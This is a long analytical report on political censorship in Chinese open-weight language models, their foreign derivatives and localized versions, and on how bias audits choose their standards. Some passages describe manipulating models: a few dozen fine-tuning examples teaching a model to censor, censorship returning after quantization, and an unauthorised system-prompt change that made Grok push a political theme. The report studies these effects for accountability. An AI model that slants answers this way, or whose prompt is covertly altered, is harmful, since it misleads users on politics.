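Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, both Chinese originals and derivatives, in several languages, including those of the models' intended customers. They checked the answers for "hard propaganda", which repeats slogans and states the government's position flatly, and "soft propaganda", which selects favourable facts or plays down criticism. They opened a new conversation for each question and asked it three times when they doubted the first answer.

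No company's models were completely free of official influence, but one selectively positive answer can be enough to fail that standard. The researchers did not run the same political test on American models, and Vals AI found that some non-Chinese models also occasionally repeat Chinese government narratives. The individual cases are more informative than the overall result.

The clearest example is a model that Abeja, a Japanese company that Google and Nvidia have invested in, built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained for Japanese. When the researchers asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations and added the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it wrote that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". It described the Senkaku Islands as under Japanese control when the question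 used only their Japanese name, but as Chinese territory since ancient times when the question also included their Chinese name, Diaoyu.

The mention of Alibaba Cloud is strong evidence that Abeja's model inherited behaviour from Qwen, since a Japanese company is unlikely to have trained its model to name a competitor as its maker. It is less clear how much of the original behaviour remained. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B seemed almost free of political control at first, and listed criticisms of China's reputation in English, Malay and Vietnamese, though not in Thai or Hindi. Colville and colleagues do not report its answers in Japanese. Asking both models the same questions in Japanese would show whether Abeja's training had weakened the official line, left it unchanged or accidentally brought it out.

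Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking shows what can happen when a model leaves its maker's service. The researchers compared the company's international website, where the model could search the web, with a copy on Hugging Face that could not:

| Subject | Company's website, with search | Copy on Hugging Face, without search |
|---|---|---|
| Religious freedom | Balanced | Close to official positions |
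| Taiwan's democracy | Balanced | Close to official positions |
| Xinjiang | Began with foreign sources, then stopped and refused | Close to official positions |

The copy without the company's filter was the less open of the two. It also lacked the website's search results, which included material from Human Rights Watch and an Australian research institute, and answered from its weights instead. Colville and colleagues think that search probably explains the difference, but they did not isolate its effect, and Moonshot may have given the website's version extra training. If search is the reason, a foreign company that installs Kimi could make the model's answers better or worse depending on the quality of the sources it connects.

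The company that runs a downloaded model can also affect its answers. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1-0528, through several hosting companies, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Some hosts returned stock replies much more often than others. A buyer who changes hosts may need to test the model again.

### Attempts to remove the controls

A company can also try to remove a model's political controls. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did so with DeepSeek R1 in February 2025 and named the result R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Perplexity hired experts, built a training set around 300 subjects that China censors, and then post-trained the model further.

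Perplexity tested the model on over 1,000 examples in several languages. Human reviewers and LLM judges estimated how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and says its mathematics and reasoning remained as good as the original model's.

China Media Project tried the free version and found that it handled most disputed subjects with more nuance in English, but that its answers in Chinese had barely changed. They still described Taiwan as having been part of China "since ancient times" and dismissed reports of abuses in Xinjiang as politically motivated. The group gives examples but no counts, so it is hard to say how common such answers were. Even so, they are difficult to reconcile with Perplexity's description of the model.

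Perplexity's training examples may have been mostly in English, or its test may have given too much weight to evasion and so missed answers that firmly declare Taiwan to be Chinese. Either explanation would fit the experiments of Naseh and colleagues, in which a few dozen examples were enough to teach a model to censor a subject. Adding a control can take much less work than finding every language and phrasing in which an old one still works.

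Even when retraining removes a model's censorship, the change may not last. Developers often compress, or "quantize," a model by storing its weights as less precise numbers so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Colville and colleagues cite work by Rager and colleagues in which a retrained model's censorship returned after compression. Someone who downloads a compressed copy can therefore get a model that the retraining company never tested.

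Other companies passed on the official line while training for other purposes, or apparently did no retraining. Bespoke Labs, a Californian start-up, trained its Stratos model on output from DeepSeek R1. Stratos's answer to a question about Taiwan began by recommending an open mind and respect for other views, then described Taiwan as an integral part of Chinese territory. The chip company Nvidia offered R1 to businesses for $4,500 a year per processor, and China Media Project found no sign that it had adapted the model. Nvidia describes trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility" with its customers, so customers who wanted different answers would have to adapt the model themselves.

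### Whose official positions the adapted models follow

A buyer's government may want a model that repeats its own positions instead of Beijing's. This is a form of localization, the adaptation of a model to one country's language, law or official positions. The published tests are small and are best read as case reports:

| Adapted model | Underlying model | Answers about China | Answers about the buyer's country |
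|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim's DeepSeek, India | DeepSeek R1 | Detailed, even on sensitive subjects | Refused questions about Narendra Modi |
| myShakti, India | A smaller DeepSeek model | Beijing's positions | Listed criticisms of Modi |
| NurAI, Malaysia | DeepSeek V3 | Often Beijing's positions, depending on the language | Followed conservative Islamic teaching on LGBT rights |
| K2-Think, United Arab Emirates | Qwen2.5 | Not reported | Cast doubt in Arabic on reports of abuse in Emirati-run prisons |
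| Qwen-SEA-LION, Singapore | Qwen3 | Beijing's positions in some languages | Not reported |

The two Indian models make the best comparison. Lingua Sinica's *Leapfrogging to Autocratic AI* reports a test in which researchers asked each model every question twice and compared the answers with those of the unmodified DeepSeek models. Krutrim, which belongs to the Indian ride-hailing group Ola, had replaced Chinese restrictions with Indian ones. Its version of DeepSeek answered questions about China that the original would not, and described the Himalayan border as disputed. But it would not answer questions about Modi, including who he was, and replied that it did not have "a fully formed response", while the original R1 answered them in detail.

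MyShakti, from the start-up Yotta, gave much the same answers as the unmodified model. Yotta had advertised it as India's first "sovereign" AI chatbot, but it sometimes assigned Demchok, a border area that India and China dispute, to China. When asked about a decline in the press freedom index with no country named, it wrote about China. Running a model on servers in India gives an Indian company control of the data but does not change what the model learned. Colville and colleagues later wrote that models from Indian companies refused questions about Modi, but only Krutrim's did in these tests.

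Lingua Sinica connects the difference to the Indian technology ministry's March 2024 advice to platforms, which probably applied to a large group such as Ola but not to a start-up. That can't be the whole explanation, because Krutrim's own model, Krutrim V2, gave critical answers about press freedom in India. The researchers found no government order. Krutrim may have hastily added a filter to a foreign model it did not trust, which would fit the repeated stock reply.

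NurAI mixes the positions of its Chinese and Malaysian developers. The Malaysian company Zetrix built it with technical help from DeepSeek's team and presents it as the first language model aligned with Islamic law. Colville and colleagues found that its answers in Malay and Indonesian mentioned only positive aspects of China's international reputation. It defended China's record in Xinjiang, although Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy in support of the Uyghurs. When the researchers asked in Malay whether Xi Jinping was a dictator, it advised against judging people hastily and presented this as an Islamic view.

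The model's answer on LGBT rights reflected Malaysian religious conservatism. When a user asked how to protect their rights, the response was that such behaviour was "not permissible according to Islamic teachings", with a recommendation to repent. This answer probably came from Zetrix's adaptation, since nothing in DeepSeek's training would obviously produce it.

In other cases, it is unclear whose position NurAI was following. It refused to support Taiwan's democracy because of an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the One-China principle, but Malaysia's government also has a one-China policy. When asked about an area that China, Malaysia and Indonesia contest, NurAI favoured different countries depending on the language of the question. This could be deliberate, since the service has separate settings for Malaysian, Indonesian and international users, or it could come from different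 training text in each language.

The researchers also found that a misplaced apostrophe in an English question about Taiwan's history changed the model's answer from a balanced one to the official Chinese position. They infer that unusual wording can make an adapted model revert to its original training. This is plausible because fine-tuning examples seldom contain such errors. However, the researchers asked doubtful questions only three times, and these models' answers vary between attempts. To establish the effect, they would need to test many misspelt and correctly spelt versions of the same questions.

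K2-Think, from a university in the United Arab Emirates, gave different accounts of prisons the country had run in Yemen. It described the reported abuses in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable, mentioned the government's denials and recommended an "objective" investigation. Colville and colleagues think the Arabic answer echoes Chinese official rhetoric. The model could have learned to defend governments in general from Qwen, its base model, but the university might also have trained it to protect the country's image, or the Arabic web text in the training data might have been favourable to the Emirates. The researchers do not report how the unmodified Qwen answered the question in Arabic, which would help distinguish these explanations.

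Singapore's government-supported SEA-LION programme adapts models to Southeast Asian languages. A version built on Qwen3 repeated official Chinese positions in some languages but not in others. Colville and colleagues cite a compressed copy, so compression may have contributed to the inconsistency. The result still suggests that training a model for several languages can leave more of its original politics in some languages than in others.

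### American models abroad

The United States also promotes its AI systems overseas. Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on the same day as the order against "woke AI", created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the packages it selects. The order aims to spread American technology and reduce dependence on adversaries' technology. It sets no rules for how an exported model should answer political questions, so that depends on the developer, the buyer and local law.

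The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Foreign buyers could alter the American models as freely as Krutrim altered DeepSeek. Kamińska and Klynina's tests of adaptations of Google's Gemma had already shown that a derivative's politics are hard to predict from the country it serves.

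OpenAI offers localization as a service. Its *Our approach to localization* says that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us", not just translations of existing systems. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, the company is exploring ways to adapt one global model to local needs. In Estonia, it is testing a ChatGPT for students that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods. This raises few concerns about source trust, because Estonian pupils need to know what their schools teach.

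Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI and G42 have discussed a special version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. G42's chair is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. The version would use the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One anonymous person who worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but that account does not show that OpenAI agreed to this.

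OpenAI would also keep the global ChatGPT available in the Emirates, adapted where local law prohibits content. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* adds that the service would notify users when content broke the rules. This would let users know to look elsewhere for what the law had removed. K2-Think's Arabic answer about the prisons includes no such notice.

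OpenAI has published commitments that outsiders could use to judge these versions. Its rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), call human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission. In its explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI also says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

The second promise is valuable, but it applies to system messages, another name for system prompts, whereas OpenAI was expected to fine-tune the Emirati version, which changes the weights. The promise also covers OpenAI's own products, and a version that G42 distributed might not count as one. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by extending the promise to fine-tuning and to versions that partners distribute, and by letting outside researchers ask the global and Emirati versions the same questions.

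Other documented changes to American chatbots are mostly restrictions or faults instead of a foreign government's official line:

| Company | What happened | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2024 | Gemini began declining questions about elections | Users in India, the United States and other countries |
| xAI, May 2025 | An unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Users of Grok on the social network X, wherever they lived |
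| xAI, July 2025 | A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's output after it insulted President Erdoğan | Readers in Turkey |

None of these cases matches what Krutrim did to DeepSeek. Google applied its restriction at home as well as abroad, and the Turkish court blocked text Grok had already written. The South African episode is still relevant because someone changed a hosted model's political answers without retraining it, and users noticed only because the results were so strange. A subtler instruction for one country might go unnoticed for much longer.

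How each country's companies usually distribute their models affects who controls the adapted versions. A government that wants a special version of ChatGPT needs OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI can refuse, set conditions or withdraw the service. Governments and companies can adapt Qwen without anyone's permission, whether they remove Alibaba's controls, keep them or add their own, and Alibaba can't reverse the changes.

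### Arguments for and against localization

Supporters of localization point first to language. Singapore's digital minister has argued that Western models trained mainly on English text may not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours, where people speak hundreds of languages. A model that performs well in English but badly in Khmer serves Cambodians worse, whatever its politics. Price matters too, and KrASIA's *Indian companies look to Chinese LLMs as AI costs bite* reports that Indian companies are turning to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to limit spending.

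A second argument concerns values. Zetrix says that both Western and Chinese models often lack alignment with Islamic values, and Malaysia's deputy prime minister praised NurAI for harmonising religion and technology. A Muslim who asks how to calculate a religious tax wants an answer based on Islamic teaching. Critics who call every departure from a Western model's answer a distortion would have to justify using an American company's choices as the standard in Malaysia.

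Supporters also want to depend less on foreign companies and governments. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, and the House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A model that a country has already downloaded keeps working after such a decision. The head of a Nigerian start-up that builds on DeepSeek listed local control of data among DeepSeek's attractions, along with flexibility and low cost.

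Opponents reply that adopting a cheap foreign model may only replace one kind of dependence with another. CNAS (2026), an American national security research group, argues that widespread adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and embeds its ideology in foreign systems, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* focuses more on industry, arguing that cheap open models spread through factories and logistics networks, where they generate data that helps China improve its models.

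The tests of derivative models only partly support the point about ideology. Abeja's model and myShakti kept much of the official line without further action by Beijing. Two of the four Japanese models in Ito and Takaguchi's test showed little of it, and Krutrim removed what it did not want. How much remains seems to depend heavily on whether the adapting company has the money, skill and motive to change it. Ito and Takaguchi therefore expect greater risks in countries with less technical capacity than Japan.

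Colville and colleagues fear that localized models will divide the world into separate versions of the truth and help governments control information. Their objection would apply even if every Chinese control disappeared. Krutrim's refusals and K2-Think's answer in Arabic are the best examples. Several governments may also find a localized model easier to control than the open web, because one company produces all of the model's answers.

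Some disagreements about localization are easier to settle by asking whether the correct answer differs between countries. It does for vaccination schedules, school curricula and the legal age of marriage, so a model that gives the American answer everywhere is wrong. The answer to whether guards tortured prisoners in Yemen does not depend on where the user lives. Religious and moral advice falls between these cases, because a model can accurately explain what a tradition teaches without presenting it as the only possible view. NurAI instead answered a question about legal rights with a call to repent.

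National law is the most difficult part, because it can forbid an accurate answer. A company that ignores the law may lose access to the country, leaving users with a more restricted local service. One that obeys can still either tell users that it has withheld something or hide the omission in a smooth answer. Supporters and critics of localization could both reasonably prefer that it tell users.

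### Proposals to disclose the underlying model

Users can't take a model's origins into account if they don't know them. The licences of many Chinese open-weight models let a company build a product without naming the original model. Even with a product as well known as Composer 2, the public didn't learn its origin until an outsider worked it out.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The list would be useful even without the ban. A hospital that found Qwen in its appointment software could decide the risk was small, while a newspaper that found it in a research assistant might test it on Chinese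 politics first.

Colville and colleagues propose amending the European Union's AI Act so that any company offering an AI product must prominently disclose the underlying model. They describe a gap in the present rules, in which a developer outside the EU adapts DeepSeek and publishes it under a new name, and a European company then downloads the renamed model and offers it to the public. The Act focuses more on whether people know they are dealing with AI than on whether they know which AI it is.

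They also point out that the Act may encourage companies to leave a model's political controls in place. A company would remove those controls by retraining the model, but a company that substantially retrains or rebrands someone else's model can become a "provider", which has heavier duties than a company that only deploys it. Disclosure alone would not change this incentive, but lawmakers could give lighter treatment to retraining that a company documents and tests.

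Colville and colleagues expect their proposal to add no financial or bureaucratic burden. This is believable for a chatbot with one underlying model, but less so for a company such as DoorDash, which uses 25 families of Chinese models. Some products also have no single origin. Bespoke Labs used both Qwen and DeepSeek for its models, and a label that named only one would omit the other's influence on the answers.

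China requires applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use. This rule helps officials supervise more than it helps users make informed choices, but it shows that companies can display such information without much difficulty.

Naming the underlying model would be only a starting point, because the label "built on Qwen" would apply both to the Japanese derivative that refused or hedged on 35.7% of sensitive questions and to the two that never did. The label would also leave out any restrictions the buyer had added, such as Krutrim's on Modi. A more useful disclosure would give the exact version, describe any later training and filters, and report test results in each language the product supports. Some Japanese derivatives of Chinese models have entered government-backed projects as "domestic base models", a description that Ito and Takaguchi advise treating with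 caution. With a fuller disclosure, a buyer could see which parts were domestic.

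## How the studies decide what is reliable or biased

Test results on a product label would help buyers only if buyers knew what the testers counted as a fair or accurate answer. Auditors have taken their standards from Wikipedia, ratings of news outlets, answers in English and their own political definitions. Many have had another language model score the answers. Critics in China and Russia object that most of this work relies on Western assumptions.

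### How State Media Monitor classifies outlets

Li and colleagues took their labels from State Media Monitor, which the media researcher Marius Dragomir started in 2004. State Media Monitor explains its tests in *The State Media Matrix*. Its researchers check whether at least half of an outlet's budget comes from direct state support, whether the government owns most of the outlet or picks most of its board on political grounds, and whether its journalists can make editorial decisions independently.

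The last of these is the hardest to assess. State Media Monitor's *Methodology* gives the most weight to laws and official statements that assign an outlet a propaganda role, then to press and academic reports, and then to interviews. A legal safeguard counts only if it works in practice. The researchers analyse what an outlet publishes only in some cases, so its classification shows who controls it but gives little information about its accuracy. Li and colleagues also do not judge whether the outlets' reports are true.

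| | Al Jazeera | BBC | US Agency for Global Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class in 2026 | State-controlled | Independent public | State-controlled |
| Main funding | Qatari state, by some estimates over 90% | Licence fee, about 65% of group income | US Congress |
| Appointments | Ministers choose the board and the Emir approves it | A public appointments process fills 5 of 14 board seats, including the chair | The president nominates the chief executive and the Senate confirms |
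| Editorial evidence | Avoids critical coverage of Qatar and its rulers | Serious errors, but no proof of government direction | Reports that a manager discouraged guests critical of President Trump |

Al Jazeera denies that Qatar's government controls it. It publishes no detailed accounts, so outsiders cannot verify the funding estimate. State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* cites a 2021 study which found that the Arabic channel followed unwritten guidelines in line with Qatari preferences, while the English channel had developed its own rules to protect its independence. Both channels nevertheless carry the same label. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Al Jazeera Amplifies Qatar's Clout* credits the network with challenging official accounts across the region and giving dissidents a voice, though the network also gave a platform to anti-Semitic and anti-Shia rhetoric.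 The label is therefore a better guide to Al Jazeera's coverage of Qatar than to its coverage of Egypt.

State Media Monitor's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)* rates the broadcaster independent because its charter protects editorial decisions and most of its money comes from the licence fee. It does so even though the British government renews the charter, helps to fund the World Service and agrees the World Service's objectives and languages. One could object that the licence fee resembles a tax, since viewers must pay it by law. The rating also stayed the same after a BBC documentary misleadingly joined separate passages of a speech by Donald Trump, because an editorial failure is not evidence of government control.

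### What changed at Voice of America

Until 2025, State Media Monitor rated Voice of America's parent agency independent, although the state funded and managed it. Victoria University of Wellington's *Trump silences the Voice of America* (2025) explains that a legal "firewall" barred officials from interfering in the news. It also reports criticism of the broadcaster's focus on American adversaries such as Russia and Iran, so independence had not made its choice of subjects neutral.

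State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) bases the 2025 change on President Trump's order to dismantle the agency and on the appointment of politically aligned managers. More direct evidence came later. The page, since updated, cites a January 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR that an executive had urged the Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump. Four journalists have sued, alleging that managers made Voice of America publish White House talking points almost word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. In *U.S. Agency for Global Media Announces New National Security Policy* (2026), the agency told staff to use the new policy as a framework for programming, where appropriate and consistent with its legal broadcasting standards.

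This history makes Li and colleagues' count of 9.2 million controlled American pages in their English data less reliable, because the count includes articles from years when the firewall was in place. It also includes Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, which the agency funds but does not run. State Media Monitor now says those broadcasters need separate assessments.

Merging the seven classes into two makes changes in an outlet's classification look more abrupt. An outlet can fall three classes, from "independent public" to "independent state funded and managed", and still count as independent, but if it falls one more class, all its pages move into the controlled group. The scope of the database can change too. According to State Media Monitor's *United States of America (USA)*, the American public broadcaster PBS dropped out of the database in 2025 and returned a year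 later as an independent outlet.

### Reliability ratings and press-freedom scores

Media Bias/Fact Check, the American site whose ratings several of the reliability comparisons use, tries to judge accuracy. A small team reads a sample of an outlet's stories, examines its sources and looks for failed fact checks. The team scores political bias separately, on a left–right scale that follows American politics and fits a Chinese party newspaper badly. Critics object that having so few reviewers leaves much room for personal judgement.

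*Brand-as-Memory* treats these ratings as the truth, so it counts the model's ranking of the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror* as an error, although the website could be wrong instead. The ratings are also public, and the model may have been trained on them. The correlation of 0.88 could therefore partly show that the model had learned the website's opinions.

Reporters Without Borders produces the World Press Freedom Index from a count of abuses against journalists and a questionnaire for press specialists in each country. The index covers politics, law, economics, society and safety. India's government has rejected its ranking, partly because so few people answer the questionnaire. The breadth of the index is a more serious problem for studies of state control, because a country's score falls if criminal gangs start to attack reporters, even when the government leaves newspapers alone.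 Waight and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their analysis with narrower measures of censorship and media control.

These ratings also share evidence. Reporters Without Borders cited the cuts at the US Agency for Global Media when it lowered the American score, and State Media Monitor then cited the lower American ranking to support its own classification. Agreement between the two about the United States would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings.

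### Wikipedia, English and liberal democracy

Wikipedia is a convenient source of reference answers on disputed territory because it covers hundreds of disputes under one neutrality policy. But Li and colleagues ask which country a territory belongs to, which combines the questions of who runs it and whose claim other governments recognise. For Crimea, those two questions have different answers, and an editor can report both accurately without choosing between them. Asking them separately would turn much of the dispute into questions of documented fact.

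Waight and colleagues compared other languages with English because English dominates training data and some research suggests that models use it as an internal intermediate step when they work in other languages. English is therefore a reasonable reference point for measuring differences, but these reasons don't show that the English answers are fair.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for a reference language. They asked 11 models from five countries to write about 14 topics, such as immigration and democracy, in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones. A simple classifier learned to separate that model's arguments for and against, then placed its neutral passages on a scale between them. The prompt's language and its interactions with other factors accounted for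 62% of the systematic differences in where the neutral passages fell, and the choice of model accounted for 12%.

Pan and Xu found the opposite order for refusals about Chinese politics, where the developer mattered more than the language. Both results can be right, because Chinese law gives developers a reason to control answers about the Communist Party but little reason to control answers about renewable energy. One weakness of the method is that a model distorts the scale used to measure it when it writes a weak case against immigration. The wording of individual prompts accounted for 88% of all the variation, which is a good reason to distrust any audit that uses only one wording for each question.

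Ozerov's definition of "pro-China lean" openly adopts a Western liberal-democratic viewpoint, but part of it does not depend on that viewpoint. Readers of any politics can check whether an answer agrees with a published Chinese position. They may disagree about whether an answer describes the government favourably, since "The state limits protest to preserve order" could be praise to a Chinese official and criticism to a liberal. Scoring the two separately would let readers who reject the liberal standard still use the scores for agreement with official positions.

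### Language models as judges

A judge model's bias distorts a comparison most when it affects one side more than the other. A judge that rates all answers as slightly too kind to Beijing will mark down both answers in a pair and may still choose correctly between them, but it can reverse the result if it favors its own developer's writing style or changes its scores because of a country's name.

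To correct any such bias in their own judges, Waight and colleagues had three research assistants label a random sample of answer pairs, and took the majority's choice. In the simplest case, the correction is

corrected rate = J + (H − Jₛ),

where J is the judge's rate for all pairs, Jₛ is its rate for the sample, and H is the human rate for the same sample. Suppose the judge prefers the Chinese answer in 80% of all pairs and 82% of the sample, while the humans prefer it in 76% of the sample. The corrected rate is 80 + (76 − 82) = 74%. The real correction was small, and the nine human raters' result for GPT-3.5 was also close to the judge's.

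This correction removes a judge's departures from human opinion, but it cannot remove a bias the humans share. Humans also disagree with each other. Two raters who scored English passages for Amayuelas and colleagues had an agreement of 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Amayuelas and colleagues also had three judges from different developers compare the models' arguments for and against each topic. The share of pairs rated uneven ranged from 2.8% to 14.1% depending on the judge, but the judges agreed on which topics were most uneven and which side the models helped more. An audit with a single judge can therefore be useful for comparing topics or models even when its overall percentage is unreliable.

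*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used 5,600 pairs of prompts about invented violations of international law, such as war crimes. The prompts in each pair differed only in which country was the aggressor. Seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China classified the act, rated its severity, or argued for one side. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged how much the two answers in each pair differed, on a scale from 0 to 15, and a second judge, GLM-4.7 from China's Z.ai, repeated the scoring. To test whether the judges reacted to the names of countries, both rescored some pairs with the names hidden. Two people also scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores.

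All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontroversial ones. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for one of the Qwen3.5 models. The main conclusions held under both judges, and hiding the names changed the scores only slightly. This design avoids having to decide which real government is right, because the facts in each pair are identical. But the scores measure only unequal treatment, so a model could do well by treating every country equally and still be wrong about the law.

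### The charge of Western bias

In December 2024, a journalism professor at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that China should consider how generative AI could offer an "alternative narrative" to "Western-centrism". China Media Project quotes the article, which appeared in a journal under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. The article is a policy proposal with no measurements, so it is weak evidence that Western models are biased, though the concern deserves a better argument.

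The argument that these tests favor American models does not depend on Washington censoring them. American developers train on text that mostly reflects the press, universities and habits of their own society, and researchers from similar societies write the questions, choose the ratings and hire the human judges. Under those conditions, an American model will look neutral because it shares the test's assumptions, while a Chinese model will look biased wherever its answers differ, even where the Western account is incomplete.

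The best evidence for this view comes from *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, mostly at Ghent University. They tested 19 models, including models from Russia, the Gulf states, China and the United States, on 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model first answered a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, it read its description and judged what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers converted these ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them across the figures who shared each of 61 labels, such as support for human rights or nationalisation.

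American models answering in English were more favourable than Chinese models answering in Chinese towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Western models as a group relatively favoured people associated with equality, minorities and human rights. These are also preferences, though a liberal reader might see them as plain decency. Buyl and colleagues conclude that neutrality is a cultural and ideological idea, and they decline to call any model biased. They also warn that governments could abuse rules requiring neutral models, a concern that applies to the later American order on federal AI purchases.

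Having each model rate its own descriptions avoids imposing one judge's politics on every model, but each score then combines how a model describes people with how it reads descriptions. A model that treats party loyalty as a virtue might rate a factual account of a loyal official as positive, while another would rate the same text as neutral. Having every model rate the same descriptions would separate the two effects. The researchers included only people with Wikipedia summaries in all six languages, which overrepresented Westerners. They also checked each description against Wikipedia to confirm that the model knew the person, which could have removed some of the descriptions that censorship had distorted most.

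The American models in the study did not share one outlook, which counts against a simple version of the charge. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. The study can't show how much of any model's outlook comes from its country, company or training text.

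### Questions with checkable answers

Defenders of the audits can reply that many of the questions, such as whether a person was in prison on a given date, have answers that don't depend on anyone's ideology. If a model refuses to answer or makes up a different answer, an auditor can score that without deciding whether the imprisonment was just.

Beijing and the Nobel committee agreed that Liu Xiaobo was in prison when he won the Nobel Peace Prize, though Beijing called him a criminal and the committee called his sentence unjust. In December 2009, a Chinese court sentenced him to eleven years for inciting subversion, and the committee announced the prize the following October. The model in Pan and Xu's audit that described Liu as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist was wrong by either side's standard.

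*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) includes the question of whether the heritage of Goguryeo belongs to Korea or China. Goguryeo was an ancient kingdom whose territory now lies in both North Korea and north-eastern China. Historians can establish where its capitals were, but that does not determine which modern nation inherits it. The South Korean model tended to support Korea's claim, while the Chinese model leaned less strongly towards China's. A model from a democracy can therefore favour its own country's account, and can do so more strongly than a Chinese model does.

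| Model's response | Liu Xiaobo question | Goguryeo question |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a direct answer | "Yes" is right and "no" is wrong | Either answer takes one country's side |
| Refuses | Withholds a fact that Beijing acknowledges | May be reasonable caution |
| Invents a detail | Wrong | Wrong, but correcting it does not settle the question |

Some questions can be only partly checked. An auditor can grade a model on whether Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, but not on the exact number of deaths, because the government has never allowed an independent count. A standard based on checkable facts therefore works less well the more a state has prevented independent checks.

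The reply also works better for refusals and fabrications than for steered answers. Asked about China's international reputation, Qwen3 wrote that the world increasingly views it positively. China Media Project notes that polls can test this claim, and that a 2025 Pew Research Center survey found views of China broadly negative but improving. Qwen3's answer is roughly consistent with the trend but omits that views were still broadly negative. To mark it down, an auditor has to decide that a fair answer would have included both facts. This is a modest judgement about relevance, and the auditor can apply the same rule to every country in the survey.

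Even a list of factual questions can be one-sided if they are all about prisoners in China. An auditor could add matching questions about other countries, such as whether the United States imprisoned Reality Winner for leaking a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. A model from any country should be able to confirm that it did.
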